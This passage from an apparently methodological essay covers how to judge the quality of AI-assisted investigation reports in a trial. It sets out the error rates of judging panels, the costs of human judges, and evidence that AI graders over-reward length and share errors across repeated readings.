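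| Two of three | 25% | 67% | 90% |
| All three | 1% | 8% | 51% |
| Two of three, and a second panel confirms | 0.8% | 10% | 80% |

A second panel is better than requiring unanimity. It cuts the risk about as much and rejects far fewer adequate versions. It also adds little reading, because only versions that pass the first panel need a second. The judges on the second panel must be new and must not know that the version has already passed.

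Another remedy is to judge fewer versions. The judges start with the final version and, if it passes, move to one in the middle. If that one fails, they search the later half for the crossing point, and if it passes, they search the earlier half. With ten inadequate versions followed by an adequate one, the panel judges only three of the ten, which cuts the risk from 25% to 8%, or from 67% to 28% with the more lenient judges. This search assumes that work never becomes inadequate again once it is adequate. An investigator who finds the right cause at hour 12 and drops it at hour 16 would violate that assumption, so the staff should check the dated statements for changes of mind and have the panel judge the versions on either side of each one.

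To address shared blind spots, a trial needs to give judges something other than prose to assess. Before the judges see the one-page statement, staff can rerun the code and compare every number in the statement with the output it came from. The judges can then spend their time on whether the evidence supports the answer. Ma and colleagues suggest that people who assess AI-assisted work should also look at logs and hold a short live discussion, since a person who can't explain an analysis may not have checked it. However, a discussion would reveal which trial arm the participant was in, and it can only test the final version. A trial could hold the discussion after the panel's decision and report how many of the accepted answers participants could defend.

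The organisers also need to know their judges' error rates. Before the trial, they could take 40 finished reports, plant a serious flaw in each, and have an AI system polish half of them. If the judges accept many more of the polished reports, the trial will overstate the speedup, and the organisers can rewrite the standard or train the judges before it starts. If three judges read all 40 reports, an estimated error rate of 10% would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points, or less accurate if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. The organisers could use this estimate to tell good judges from bad ones, but not to correct the trial's results precisely.

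### The cost of judges, and whether AI can help

Suppose a judge needs half an hour to read one version. Three judges reading eleven versions would spend 16.5 hours per task, nearly as long as the investigation. For 100 tasks, at the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers in early 2025, judging would cost about $250,000. If the judges search backwards from the final version, they need to read only four versions, which lowers the cost to $90,000. Confirming one pass per task with a second panel adds about $22,500. Experts who can judge such work are also scarce, and the trial can't use anyone who took part or who knows the investigators' projects well enough to recognise them.

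AI judges would cost very little, but the evidence suggests that they make the errors that would damage this procedure most. In the Cambridge-led study, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. Their marks matched the experts' degree class only about half the time, with accuracy between 35% and 65% depending on the instructions. They marked strong essays too low and weak ones too high. They also gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences, which an investigator with AI can produce without effort.

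The same models gave an essay almost exactly the same mark each time they read it. In a trial, organisers could mistake this consistency for reliability. Three readings by one model would agree almost perfectly but share the same errors, so they would count as only one judge. Newer models may mark better, but organisers would have to show this with their own tests, using work with planted flaws.

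The grading in Ma and colleagues' study points to a more limited role. The AI model drafted all 160 scores, and the experts changed only 15. Most of those changes were to the 20 scores for whether the predictive model was valid, so the AI got at least 8 of the 20 wrong, sometimes because it failed to spot the circularity. The experts saw the AI's scores before giving their own, which may have discouraged them from changing more. The AI therefore judged fairly well whether the parts were there, but it was poor at judging whether the predictive model was valid, which decided whether the work was any good.

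AI could sensibly check that each version contains what the standard requires, that its citations exist and that its numbers match the logs. Versions that lack a required test can fail without a human reader, as long as people check a sample of the rejections from each arm. The human judges decide whether the rest are adequate. AI can also mark the cases where it disagrees with the panel so that another person can review them, which the Cambridge-led team calls acting as a second pair of eyes. It should do this for passes and rejections alike, in both arms, or it will bring back the imbalance that the blinding was meant to remove. The checking model should differ from the one the investigators used, because a model that overlooked a mistake while helping to write a report may overlook it again.
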